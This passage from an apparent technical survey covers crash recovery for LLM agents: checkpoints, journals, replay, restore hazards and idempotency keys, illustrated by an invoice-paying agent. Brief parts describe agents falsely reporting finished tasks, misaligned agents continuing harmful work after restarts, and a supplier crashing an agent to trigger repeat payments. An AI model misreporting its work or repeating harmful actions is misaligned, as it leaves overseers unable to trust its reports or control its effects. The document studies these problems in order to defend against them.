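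The agents rarely recovered. GPT 5.5 did best, completing 25.5% of tasks in at least one of three tries when it resumed 20 steps after the mistake. No agent noticed more than 44.0% of its errors at any resumption point. GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of a related set of tasks from a clean start, but those tasks were shorter, and the recovery test used only tasks that the agent had already failed. The experiment also had no group that restarted with a new context, so it doesn't show whether a new context would have helped the agents recover.

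Agents recover from many ordinary errors without a restart. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, compared with 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Restarting at the first error would therefore end some runs that would have succeeded.

### When a clean start fails again

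Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, offers a simple model of what a failed attempt does to the next one. The first attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀. If it fails and stays in the context, each later attempt succeeds with a lower probability, *p*₁. The chance of success within *K* attempts is then

*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀) × [1 − (1 − *p*₁)^(*K* − 1)].

One company's coding agent solved 76.1% of problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had the same chance of success, independent of the others, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang's formula matches the 81.2% figure if *p*₁ is 11.3%. He concludes that developers should always clear the context before a retry.

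The data offer little support for that advice. Yang chose *p*₁ to match a single number, so the match was guaranteed. His comparison also shows that clean retries are far from independent. An agent called USEagent solved 33.2% of problems in one attempt and 49.5% in five fresh attempts, whereas five independent attempts would have solved 86.7%. Some problems are too hard for a given agent however often it restarts, so its failures on them recur like Bohrbugs. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max solved 22.8% of tasks on the first attempt and only 27.9% at least once in three attempts.

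*Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models, notes that clearing the context also "discards the diagnosis along with the hazard". For example, an agent that has just learned that a command deletes files will not know this after a clean restart. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested 185 tasks that an agent had previously got wrong. Plain retrying solved 9.7% of them in all three later encounters, while an agent that kept a lesson from its mistake solved 18.9%. But if the lesson is wrong, a saved note can carry a fault forward just as an old context does.

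### Going back part of the way

A developer can also return the agent to a point just before the mistake and tell it what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. The system records the context and the files in the agent's working folder each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges itself stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes a short note on what it has learned. The system restores the context and files to that point, adds the note and lets the agent continue.

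The team tested the system on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of five to twelve requirements. When an agent submitted its work, it learned only about the first requirement it had not met. A run ended in failure if the agent got stuck on the same requirement five times in a row. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4, including those for versions of the system with one component removed.

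| What the agent could do after a failure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on from where it was | 62.2% |
| Go back, with files, context and note | 87.8% |
| Go back, but keep the old context | 65.9% |
| Go back, but without the note | 51.2% |
| Go back, but leave the files as they were | 43.9% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than never rolling back. An agent without the note can repeat its mistake, and an agent whose context is restored but whose files are not has a history that no longer matches those files. Restoring an agent after a crash can therefore do harm, even from an intact checkpoint of the conversation, if the files have changed since the checkpoint was saved.

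Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 failed runs and had the agents try again from exactly the same state. Agents that could only continue completed 8% of the tasks, compared with 30% for agents that could go back.

Restarting from the beginning, with notes from earlier attempts, had mixed results. Agents that restarted did better than agents that carried on in the main test, but on another set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, they completed 70.8% of tasks, compared with 78.7% for agents that carried on and 83.1% for agents with AgentRewind. One case from the main test suggests why. Agents had to repair a software library and then produce a catalogue without altering six deliberately broken files. An agent that carried on overwrote the six files and could not recreate them exactly. An agent that restarted got the files back but lost its finished repairs each time, and after 26 restarts it still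 had not met every requirement. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before it made the catalogue, so it kept the repairs and recovered the files.

AgentRewind restores only the working folder, so it could not recover a €4,000 payment. It also needs outside validation to detect that an agent is stuck. In the experiments, agents found out from the hidden list whenever they submitted wrong work, but the invoice agent has no such list.

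### Faults that do not stop the program

Crash-restart designs usually assume that components are fail-stop, meaning that a faulty one halts visibly instead of continuing with wrong results. Gray wanted programmers to make programs do this by checking every input, intermediate result and output, and stopping the program at the first error. The timeouts that Candea and Fox recommend help with components that hang, but not with Byzantine failures, in which a component answers promptly and wrongly. Lowell's team made an assumption similar to fail-stop in their theory, yet between 7% and 9% of the runs in their experiment finished without a crash and gave incorrect output.

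A mistaken agent often fails in this way. In one of Hu's examples, a user asked for his usual order from a restaurant. The agent, Kimi-K3, failed to open the order history at step 3, kept building on the mistake and at step 43 falsely reported that it had finished. Across all failed runs, the median delay before an error became evident was 17 steps, and in about 60% of cases the error wasn't evident until the last step.

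Some models come closer to fail-stop behaviour than others. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which tests agents on finding their way through a large collection of tools, GPT-5.4 tended to give up when it failed, so the operator could at least see that something had gone wrong. Gemini-3.5-Flash ended 90.8% of its failures in the standard setting by searching until it ran out of options, which a limit on time or spending would catch. DeepSeek-V4-Flash included wrong values from its tools in its answer in 58.8% of its failures, and Llama-3.3-70B did so in 81.7%. Newer models fail less often overall. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports a failure rate in a sample of conversations of 41.7% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and under 10% for newer models, although failures with no visible sign remain the most common kind.

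A misaligned agent, which pursues something other than what its operators want, would also keep running. Restarting it from its old context might continue the unwanted behavior. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) proposes testing this by having an agent resume a harmful task with only the instruction "Continue". Restarting with a new context would help if something in the conversation had caused the behavior, but not if the tendency came from training, because every restart loads the same model.

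### Checks and second opinions

These faults have to be detected before a restart can help. Lowell and colleagues recommend that programs check their own data often, especially just before saving it. A check at that point turns a silent fault into a crash while the last checkpoint is still sound. The invoice agent's harness could compare each account number with the company's list of suppliers before saving the agent's decision and sending the money.

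A check written as ordinary code is unaffected by the model's misunderstandings, but somebody has to write it. The programs that checked the work in the AgentRewind experiments average 379 lines per task, and the researchers had set the requirements for those tasks in advance. For open-ended work, such as a market analysis, nobody may know how to write the check.

A language model can review work that no simple program can judge, but it is a limited critic of its own work. Research reviewed in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) suggests that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but often succeed once they know where the error is. A vague suspicion that something is wrong helps much less. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, agents that noticed an inherited error completed the task in 15.6% of runs, hardly more than the 12.2% for agents that did not. After the team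 trained a small model on examples of successful recovery, the share of errors it noticed rose, but only from 19.9% to 35.2%.

A separate reviewer can also make agents perform worse. Zhuang's team tested a reviewer that checked every action before the agent took it and rejected those it classified as unsafe. With GPT-5.4, agents under review did markedly worse than agents that simply continued, but with a smaller model the two did about equally well.

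Comparing the answers of several copies can expose a silent fault. But Gray pointed out that while two copies executing the same instructions in step protect against a broken processor, both will hit any programming mistake at the same moment and fail in the same way. Copies of one language model do a little better because their word choice is partly random. If one copy misreads an account number by bad luck, two others may outvote it. But if the invoice is worded in a way that regularly leads the model to make a mistake, the copies will probably agree on the wrong answer, and copies of a misaligned model may all prefer the same wrong action. The weak results of repeated fresh attempts suggest that such shared failures are common.

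The traditional answer to shared mistakes is N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs for the same job. The nearest equivalent for agents is to have a different model redo or check the work. Hu's team gave their recovery-trained model the failed runs of Kimi-K3. When it took over immediately after the mistake, it detected 25.0% of the errors, compared with 13.9% for Kimi-K3 itself. When it took over 25 steps later, both detected 15.0%. The early advantage may come more from the training than from the change of model. Because this advantage disappeared with delay, a second model would probably help the invoice agent more by checking each payment before it goes out than by reviewing the whole batch at the end of the day.

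## Saving and restoring an agent's progress

Developers save an agent's progress in two main ways. A checkpoint records the agent's state at a boundary, such as the end of a step, and recovery resumes from there. A journal records the result of each operation as it finishes. Recovery then uses a process called replay, which reruns the program from the beginning but supplies the recorded results instead of repeating those operations.

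### Checkpoints and journals

Suppose the invoice agent's harness handles each invoice in one step with three tool calls, and crashes just after the second call returns.

| Tool call | State at the crash | Recovery from a checkpoint at the start of the step | Recovery from a journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 1017 | Done | Reads it again | Takes the text from the journal |
| Pay €4,000 | Done | Pays again | Takes the bank's confirmation from the journal |
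| Write the receipt | Not done | Writes it | Writes it |

This follows an example in *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* (van Dongen, 2026). Van Dongen objects that a checkpoint records the state at a boundary but not how far the code got after it. He was writing for Restate, which makes journal software, but LangChain, which makes checkpoint software, describes the behaviour in the same way. According to *Durable execution*, LangChain's guide to saving progress in LangGraph, a resumed workflow goes back to the start of the current node (LangGraph's name for a step) rather than continuing from the line where it stopped.

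The two methods can overlap. LangGraph lets a developer wrap each operation inside a node in a "task" and saves the task's result, which adds a small journal to the checkpoint. The developer also chooses when LangGraph writes to disk. In "exit" mode it saves only when the run ends or pauses for a person, so a crash partway through loses everything since the run began. In "async" mode it saves while the next step is running, with a small risk of a crash before the save finishes. In "sync" mode it finishes saving before the next step starts, which is slower.

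A journal shortens the period in which a crash can cause a duplicate payment but does not eliminate it. If the harness crashes after the bank has sent the money but before the confirmation is written to the journal, the harness will find no entry during replay and pay again.

Developers can't always rely on a framework's guarantees. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five agent frameworks using small programs that counted how often each action ran, without a language model. LangGraph 1.2.9 did not repeat recorded work after a planned pause, but it did after a forced kill (`kill -9`). CrewAI 1.15.2 repeated finished work that had outside effects, contrary to its documentation. pydantic-graph 1.x could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step. Khan does not estimate how often these faults occur in practice, but a developer who tests only planned pauses could easily miss them.

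### Why replay needs the model's original answers

Temporal, which makes journal software, explains replay step by step in its *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK*. The example program takes a pizza order, looks up the distance to the customer, waits 30 minutes and sends a bill. A worker process runs the program, while a separate service keeps the journal. If the worker dies, the service detects this when a time limit expires, after ten seconds by default, and makes the job available again. A worker then runs the program from the top with the original order. Whenever the program requests an operation, the worker compares the request with the next journal entry. If they match, it returns the recorded result instead of running the operation again. After the last journal entry, the worker starts carrying out the requested operations.

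Replay therefore works only if the program makes the same requests in the same order each time. In an example from Temporal, a program draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is 50 or more. The first run draws 84 and waits. During replay, the program draws 14, skips the wait and requests a report where the journal recorded a timer, so replay cannot continue. AWS's *Determinism during replay* describes the same constraint in Amazon's cloud service, where any code outside a recorded step runs again on every replay.

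A language model would often break this rule if the program called it again during replay. Temporal therefore treats each model call as an outside operation and records the answer. The model can then be unpredictable, because the program around it always does the same thing when given the same answers. Temporal (2025) gives the example of a holiday-planning agent that books flights to Whistler in Canada and crashes before it finds a hotel. If the agent restarts without the recorded answer and asks the model for a new plan, it may book flights to Japan, and somebody will have to cancel the first booking.

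Developers can't avoid this by making the model repeat itself. *Chronicle* (2026) notes that models do not give exactly reproducible output even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), researchers reran an experiment that a network error had cut short, using the same model, prompts and random seeds. The new output differed from the part that had already finished, so they replaced the entire run instead of attaching a new ending to the old beginning. Longer delays add another problem because companies change the models they host. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats sending the same prompt a month later as a new experiment.

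*Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out the conditions for faithful replay. The code, settings and starting point must stay the same, and the program must behave predictably given its inputs, though the model itself need not. The journal must contain every model answer, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the agent's state. The replay software must check that each request matches the recorded one before returning the recorded result.

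If the harness crashes while the model is still answering, it has no complete answer to reuse. It can safely ask again, provided that nothing has acted on the unfinished answer. Some providers make asking again unnecessary. Cloudflare advises developers who use one of OpenAI's services to save the response's identifier while the response streams in, so that a restarted agent can fetch the completed answer without using extra tokens. To follow the Save-work rule, the harness must write each answer to the journal before acting on it.

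A journal preserves the model's bad decisions too, so an operator who wants the agent to reconsider one must remove that decision and everything after it from the journal.

### Managed Agents

Managed Agents, the hosted service that Anthropic described in April 2026, combines a journal with a harness and a sandbox that the company can replace separately. Anthropic's engineers moved the journal, called the session, out of the container. Programs can add events to it but can't change past entries.

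The harness adds each event to the session's log with the emitEvent command. If the harness fails, the wake command starts a new one for the same session, and getSession fetches the log. The log contains earlier answers from Claude, Anthropic's model, so the new harness can put them back into the context without asking for them again.

When a sandbox fails, the harness treats this as a failed tool call and reports the error to Claude, which decides whether to retry. If Claude retries, the system can build a new sandbox from a standard recipe. The recipe recreates only the starting environment, so the agent would lose any edits it had not saved elsewhere, for instance by pushing its code to a shared repository.

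Anthropic reports that the new design cut the median wait for the first piece of a response by about 60% and the 95th-percentile wait by over 90%. The waits fell because the model no longer has to wait for a sandbox before it starts, and some sessions never need one. Anthropic gives no figures for how often recovery succeeds, how much work is lost in a failure or how often a resumed agent repeats an action. It also does not explain what a new harness does when the last event is a tool call with no result, which for the invoice agent could be a payment.

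### What a checkpoint covers

The twelve checkpoint systems that Wu and colleagues examined in *Safe to Resume?* fall into three groups.

| What the checkpoint covers | Examples | What it saves | What it leaves out, besides outside services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework state | LangGraph, CrewAI | Conversation, intermediate results, finished and pending steps | Project files and running programs |
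| Workspace files | Hermes, Cline | Project files, sometimes with a position in the conversation | Running programs, installed software and files outside the project |
| Whole sandbox or virtual machine | E2B | Files, memory and running programs | Anything the agent software keeps outside the sandbox |

Checkpoints may cover less than their category suggests. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, leaves files larger than 10 megabytes out of its checkpoints and by default keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project. An agent that spent a day building a large dataset could therefore restore its project and find the dataset missing or out of date.

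Organisations that test AI models have the same problem, because some of their tests run for days. *Agent Checkpointing*, a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains how the institute's testing software, Inspect, saves an agent's progress. Inspect saves the conversation, any other state that the agent registers, and chosen folders in the sandbox. It does not save running programs or unfinished tool calls. It saves only between turns, so if a tool call takes ten minutes, the next checkpoint has to wait until the call finishes. Inspect completes each checkpoint by writing a small record that makes it valid. If a crash comes before that, Inspect discards the incomplete checkpoint and uses the previous one.

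Operators may not discover that some progress wasn't saved until they try to resume. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, runs its tests with software based on Inspect. According to METR's *Checkpointing & resume*, once an operator turns checkpoints on, the software makes one every ten minutes but saves no files from the sandbox unless the task lists them. An agent that doesn't support the feature produces no checkpoints and no error message. METR therefore tells users to confirm that checkpoints appear during a short run before relying on them for a long one. *ResearchGym* (2026), a paper on a set of research tasks that take agents 12 to 24 hours, reports that after repeated failures, OpenAI's Codex tool could silently begin a new conversation instead of stopping with an error, and the agent lost its entire context.

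A few designs try to extend a checkpoint to outside services. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that passes an agent's requests to a remote database through an intermediary program. Before the agent changes a row, the intermediary saves the old values, so a rollback can restore both the sandbox and the database. This added 1% to 3% to completion times in the paper's tests of system and database administration. However, it works only for operations that the intermediary can undo, and a bank, for example, has no obligation to offer a way to undo payments.

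### The price of saving the whole sandbox

*Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from *Safe to Resume?*, measured how much a checkpoint must cover. The researchers took 100 tasks that each agent had already completed without a failure, crashed the sandbox once at a random point in each, and counted how many still ended correctly. Terminal-Bench contains varied command-line tasks, and SWE-bench contains repairs to real software projects.

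| What the system restored | Claude Code on Terminal-Bench | iFlow-cli on Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Conversation, files and running programs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A software repair depends almost entirely on the files, so restoring them was enough. Command-line tasks often need a program, such as a server, to keep running in the background, and a file checkpoint doesn't restore the running program.

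File checkpoints mostly took 20 to 100 milliseconds, while checkpoints of running programs took 700 to 1,000. Checkpoints take longer when many sandboxes share a machine. Saving 64 programs at once, each with a gigabyte of memory, took 47 seconds. With 96 sandboxes on one machine, saving everything after every turn made Claude Code's tasks take up to 3.78 times as long. Starting again from the beginning after each crash made tasks take no more than 1.52 times as long on the same benchmark.

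Crab reduces this overhead by saving only what has changed. It watches the operating system and checks after each turn whether any files or running programs differ from the last checkpoint. It doesn't rely on the agent's commands to detect changes, because a short command can run a script that does almost anything. With a few harmless exceptions, it ignores temporary files and programs that have already gone. Up to 87% of turns changed nothing that needed saving, often because the agent had only read a file. When something has changed, Crab saves it while the agent is waiting for the model's next answer, and holds the answer back until the checkpoint is complete. Even with one crash per task, Crab's runs took at most 1.9% longer than runs with no crashes and no checkpoints.

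Crab also uses a form of replay. If the agent software runs inside the sandbox, its memory changes on almost every turn, so Crab does not make a checkpoint for those changes. After a crash, the agent's memory may be from turn 2, for example, while its files are from turn 3. When the agent repeats its earlier requests to the model, Crab returns the recorded answers, without running the actions again, until the agent has caught up with its files.

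Crab's 100% success rate shows that it rebuilt the right state, but these experiments replayed recorded model answers, so they did not test how a live agent would behave after a restore. Wu, Chang and colleagues compared recorded answers with a live model in a preliminary test on 50 tasks. When they restored the conversation and files, 48% of tasks succeeded with recorded answers and 34% with the live model, which sometimes noticed that something was missing and caused further problems by trying to fix it. When they restored only the conversation, 6% succeeded with recorded answers and 28% with the live model. This suggests that a live model can sometimes repair an incomplete restore, but not reliably.

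If the sandbox crashes while a command is running, Crab restores the sandbox to its state before the command and issues the command again. Repeating the command is safe for changes inside the sandbox, since the restore removes them, but a command that had already reached an outside service could take effect twice.

### How a faithful restore can go wrong

Wu and colleagues offer a model that explains why even a perfect copy can be unsafe. They treat an agent system as a set of parts, such as the conversation and the project files, each of which changes at its own pace. A checkpoint covers some of these parts, which they call *K*. If an operator restores the checkpoint at time *t*, the agent resumes from

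(saved state of the parts in *K*, whatever state the other parts are in, outside world at time *t*).

These three components may come from different moments, so the combination may never have existed before. The team considers a restore safe if everything the agent relies on afterward could have been true together in an uninterrupted run. They call this test execution continuity and identify five ways a restore can fail it, all of which can happen by accident.

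A checkpoint may not include all the state an agent relies on. Suppose an agent checks the settings for new software and records that they are valid, but the settings file is in a temporary folder outside the checkpoint. After a crash, the system rebuilds the folder from its original template. The agent still has its record that the settings are valid, so it may install the software with settings that nobody has checked.

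Mismatched state occurs when the checkpoint system saves both the conversation and the files but restores them from different moments. For example, an agent might fix a security flaw in a file, test the new version and record that the tests passed. The system then restores the conversation from after the tests and the file from before the fix. Both copies were saved correctly, but the agent now has a record of passing tests for a file that still contains the flaw, and may submit it.

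Outdated facts about the outside world cause a similar problem. For example, an agent saves a list of employees who may receive confidential documents, and one of them then leaves the company. If the agent resumes from the old list, it sends the next document to a former employee.

Replay can also lead to different choices. For example, an agent might run a random selection of tests on a new version of a program and find a fault, then crash before saving the result. After restarting, it draws another selection that omits the test that found the fault, and releases the faulty version. A journal would prevent this only if the agent had recorded the result in it before the crash.

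The last problem is forgotten actions. For example, an agent asks a cloud service for a new access key and crashes before recording the key's identifier. After restarting, it asks for another key. The first key still works, but the agent has no record of it, so nobody knows to cancel it.

To find out how common these problems are, the team ran 347 tasks on each of five frameworks, for a total of 1,735 runs. They restored one randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and checked whether each problem occurred. The table shows the share of runs affected.

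| Framework | Missing state | Mismatched state | Outdated outside facts | Different choices | Forgotten actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | under 1% |
| All runs | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2% |

Adding files to a checkpoint without tying them to the conversation replaces missing state with mismatched state. LangGraph and CrewAI don't save the files, so they often have missing state but never had mismatched state in these runs. Cline, a coding agent, saves the files but lets a user restore either the files or the conversation alone. Hermes restores the chosen version of the files but undoes only the latest turn of the conversation. E2B saves the sandbox's files and memory together, which eliminated both problems.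 But the model still made different choices in half of E2B's runs, and restoring a complete copy of the sandbox doesn't update its information about the outside world.

The percentages measure how often a restore creates a hazard, not how often it causes harm. The team counted any difference that could make the task fail or change its outcome. They also let each task finish before restoring a random checkpoint, whereas crash recovery normally uses the latest one. That probably gave the saved state more time to become outdated than an ordinary crash would. But the figure for forgotten actions is low because few of the tasks involved outside services, and an agent that pays invoices all day would be much more exposed to this hazard.

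### What a resumed agent must recheck

A restored context describes how things were at the checkpoint, but some of its wording can make old information seem current. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions in their runs whose meaning depended on when or where the agent read them. The most common were "now" (222 cases) and "current state" (178). An agent that resumes on Thursday with a note that an account number is "current" may not realise that the note dates from Monday. The researchers recommend saving specific values, such as the date, file version and account identity.

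Storing specific values also lets the harness recheck earlier judgments. If it saves a test result with a fingerprint of the tested file (a short code computed from the file's contents), it can recompute the fingerprint after a restore and rerun the tests if the fingerprint has changed. *StateM* (2026) describes a program that keeps a separate record of an agent's current phase, completed checks and supporting evidence. A restarted agent can query this program for the outstanding checks instead of working them out from a long transcript.

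The software may also have changed, especially after a pause of several days. Van Dongen gives the example of a tool that rates the risk of fraud from 0 to 10. While an agent is waiting for approval, the developers replace the tool with one that uses a scale from 0 to 100. The agent resumes with a saved score of 10, which meant almost certain fraud on the old scale, and reads it as safe. Van Dongen's remedy is to finish every run on the version of the code that started it. METR's software lets operators resume with altered settings, but it does not first check whether they fit the old checkpoint. Operators can safely change a time limit, but the resume can fail if they change the agent or the list of saved folders.

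Other things, such as background programs and connections to outside services, may have to be started again. METR's software does not store passwords and keys on its servers, so an operator who resumes a run must supply them again. In Managed Agents, the harness never holds the keys to outside services, so a replacement harness doesn't need to recover them.

An agent may also restart too late to continue. Cloudflare suggests that if an interrupted reply is more than a few minutes old, the developer may keep the partial text without resuming automatically, since an answer to an old question could surprise the user.

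Telling the model that something has changed may not be enough. In a case from *When Users Change Their Mind*, a user changed the starting point while an agent was comparing routes on a map website. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" field and compared routes from the wrong place. In the successful run, it corrected the field and had the website recalculate the routes before answering.

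It is therefore safer for the harness to run the most important checks in ordinary code before giving the model access to its tools. The invoice agent's harness would compare the ledger with the bank's list of payments, confirm that the manager's approval still stands, and look up the supplier's account number again. If anything differed from the saved record, the harness would update the context and withhold access to the bank until a person or a fixed rule had settled the difference.

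## Actions that a restart may repeat

The invoice agent is most vulnerable to a crash after the bank sends a payment but before the receipt reaches the ledger, because it then cannot tell from its own records whether it paid.

Suppose the agent makes 10,000 payments. Each time, there is a 0.1% chance that it crashes just before the bank receives the request, and an equal chance that it crashes after the bank has paid but before the agent writes the receipt. Each kind of crash will happen about ten times, so the restarted agent will be unsure about roughly twenty payments. If it retries them all, it pays about ten suppliers twice, which costs €40,000 if each invoice is for €4,000. If it retries none, about ten suppliers get nothing. Writing the receipt before the payment doesn't help, since a crash between the two would leave the supplier unpaid but the payment recorded as made.

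Khan tested the interval with a small program whose only outside effect was to add a line to a separate database. Killing the program just before this step left the database empty. Killing it just after the step left one line, and the resumed program added a second line every time the test was repeated.

### What to save before a payment leaves

Computer scientists who study rollback recovery, a field Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues surveyed in 2002, call a general form of this difficulty the output commit problem. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents. After a crash, a system can roll back its own programs but not a bank or a supplier. So before it sends a message outside, it must save enough to rebuild the state from which it sends the message. The Save-work rule requires the same.

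For the invoice agent, this means saving the invoice text and the model's answer, including the account number and amount, before the harness contacts the bank. A system that saves only at intervals has to save early or hold the payment until the next save. Saving a few pages of text takes far less time than a model call, so an agent can usually do it before every payment without much delay.

The harness should also record the agent's intent before each action, with a line such as "about to pay invoice 1017". After a crash, it looks for intents that have no matching result. It then has to check only the twenty payments in doubt, not all 10,000. The log also records actions that the agent would otherwise forget, such as a request for a new access key. But an intent shows only what the agent was about to do, so the harness still needs a way to find out what happened at the bank.

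### Checking with the bank

The obvious way to avoid paying twice is to check the bank's list of payments and pay only if invoice 1017 is missing. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well this works. Agents performed tasks such as charging customers and sending emails on six simulated services, and Li made some requests fail in ways that left their outcome unclear. A hidden record counted what each service had actually done. The agents didn't crash, but they faced the same uncertainty as a restarted agent that finds an intent without a result.

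The table shows how often agents caused a duplicate, for six stronger models and two weaker ones.

| What happened to the request | Stronger models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, but the service reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| It timed out and took effect 90 seconds later | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

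The stronger models did well when the reply got lost because they nearly always checked whether the first request had worked before trying again. When the request was still on its way, the check found nothing, so they sent the request again. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent saw no error and had no reason to check. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete.

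Li proves that checking alone cannot prevent duplicates unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. The bank might never receive the request, or it might receive it after a long delay. Until the delay ends, the agent sees a timeout and then a list without the payment in both cases. An agent that always gets the invoice paid in the first case must eventually send a second request. If the delay is long enough, it will do the same in the second case, and the supplier will be paid twice.

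If the longest possible delay is known, the agent can wait that long and then check. When every late request took 90 seconds, a rule that made agents wait two minutes, plus any known lag in the service's list, gave the right outcome in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting five minutes worked in 67% of episodes and waiting an hour in 84%. Fast restarts, which are an advantage in most crash-only systems, make this problem worse. If a supervisor replaces a dead harness within a second, the new harness may check before the old one's request has arrived.

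The service's list may also be out of date. Among agents that checked it after a lost reply and before retrying, 13.4% caused a duplicate when the list lagged, compared with 0.8% when it was current. The stronger models caused fewer duplicates on services with no list (13%) than on services they could check (about 30%, excluding those with built-in protection against repeats). With no list to check, they referred 87% of cases to a simulated human operator who could see the true outcome. A real company would need someone at the bank who could see the true outcome.

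### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a label that the sender attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat. The service carries out the first request with a given key and saves the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the saved result without acting again. Li's simulated billing service follows the rules of the payments company Stripe, so reusing a key with different details, such as a new amount, is an error.

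With a key, the agent can retry without first finding out what happened to the original request. It can send the same request with the same key until it gets an answer. If the original never arrived, a retry makes the payment. If the original arrived or is still on its way, the bank pays only once because both requests carry the same key. The key also prevents a second payment when the network delivers one request twice.

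Li tested this by letting every action that was unsafe to repeat accept a key, and changing nothing else. Duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of episodes, and agents attached a key in 98% of the episodes with a fault, although nobody had told them to. The remaining duplicates came from agents that didn't use keys consistently. The table covers requests that agents sent again while the original was still in transit.

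| How the agent used the key | Retries | Share that caused a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Same key both times | 432 | 0% |
| No key on the first attempt | 56 | 68% |
| A new key on the retry | 2 | 100% |

Some agents made a new key by adding "-retry1" to the old one, which defeats the purpose of the key. When a program around the model attached the keys automatically, agents got the right outcome in 99% of episodes across all the faults.

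Services store keys for a limited time. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposed standard for the tools that companies offer to agents, sets a default of 24 hours. An agent that crashes during a payment on Friday evening and resumes on Monday could send the right key and still pay twice. Either the service has to keep keys for longer than the longest pause the operator expects, or the harness has to check old payments that are still in doubt.

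### When the model words its request differently

Idempotency keys come from ordinary software, where a program retries by sending the same request again. A restarted agent may instead have its model write a new request. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a key derived from the original request may then not match.

For example, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes a key from the agent's identifier, the type of action, the content of the request and the time period in which it falls. Suppose the invoice agent first sends €4,000 with the note "Invoice 1017", and after a restart the model writes "Payment for invoice 1017" instead. The notes mean the same thing but produce different keys, so the bank pays again. The key would also change if the restarted agent had a new identifier or if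 the retry fell into the next period.

*Agent-First Tool API* computes the key only from chosen fields, so a developer can leave out the note. A key based on the supplier and the amount would block the second of two genuine €4,000 invoices from the same supplier. The invoice number is a better choice, provided the model copies it correctly each time.

A random key is even worse if the model generates a new one after a restart. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, a coding agent, running the open model Qwen3-32B. The agent transferred money through a simulated bank that rejected any transfer whose reference number it had seen before. When the researchers restored the agent to a checkpoint from just before the transfer, it made up a new reference number and paid again in all ten trials. Ten runs without a restore produced no duplicates. This was a small test of one model, but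 the result follows almost directly from the set-up, because the checkpoint did not contain the first reference number.

A dishonest supplier could use restarts to get paid more than once. In the researchers' example, an agent sends $500 to Bob and then contacts a service, run by Bob, that confirms receipts. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent, the framework restores a checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent sends Bob another $500. Bob can repeat this, and each transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records because it has its own reference number.

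The harness should therefore create the idempotency key and save it with the complete request before the first attempt. After a crash, it can resend the saved request unchanged, without calling the model. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban et al., 2027) suggests something similar, with keys derived from a fixed identifier for each task. If the model does write a new request with a different amount under the old key, a bank with Stripe's rules will reject it, and a person can find out why the two requests differ.

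Resending a payment request works better after a crash than after a termination. If the request has the same idempotency key as the original, the bank cannot pay twice, but it will make the payment if the original never arrived. An operator who has cancelled the task doesn't want that, so the harness should check with the bank whether the payment went through, without resending the request.

### The Resume Contract

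Many developers leave such details to an agent framework, so they need to know what it will do on a restart. Khan's *Resume Means Resume* proposes a standard, the Resume Contract, with six properties. The table explains each property using the invoice agent.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The agent continues from the last recorded state, not from its starting values |
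| Effect exactly-once | No crash, pause or resume makes the framework repeat a payment |
| Fork determinism | If someone deliberately returns to a pause and gives a different answer, the new branch follows the new answer |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save state that breaks its own format |
| Consume-once | One approval permits one resume, and delivering it again has no effect |
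| Recovery determinism | Two recoveries from identical records skip and repeat the same steps |

Khan adds that a framework must also be able to finish the task, since one that never resumed anything would never repeat a payment.

AutoGen AgentChat was the only one of the five frameworks to pass every test Khan gave it, but Khan tested it on only three of the six properties. It restored its state without repeating any effects and rejected state that Khan had tampered with. LangGraph repeated finished work after a kill and saved state in an invalid format without warning. LlamaIndex Workflows can repeat the part of a step that comes before a wait, but this is documented behavior. pydantic-graph avoided duplicates after a crash in the middle of a step only because it could not resume.

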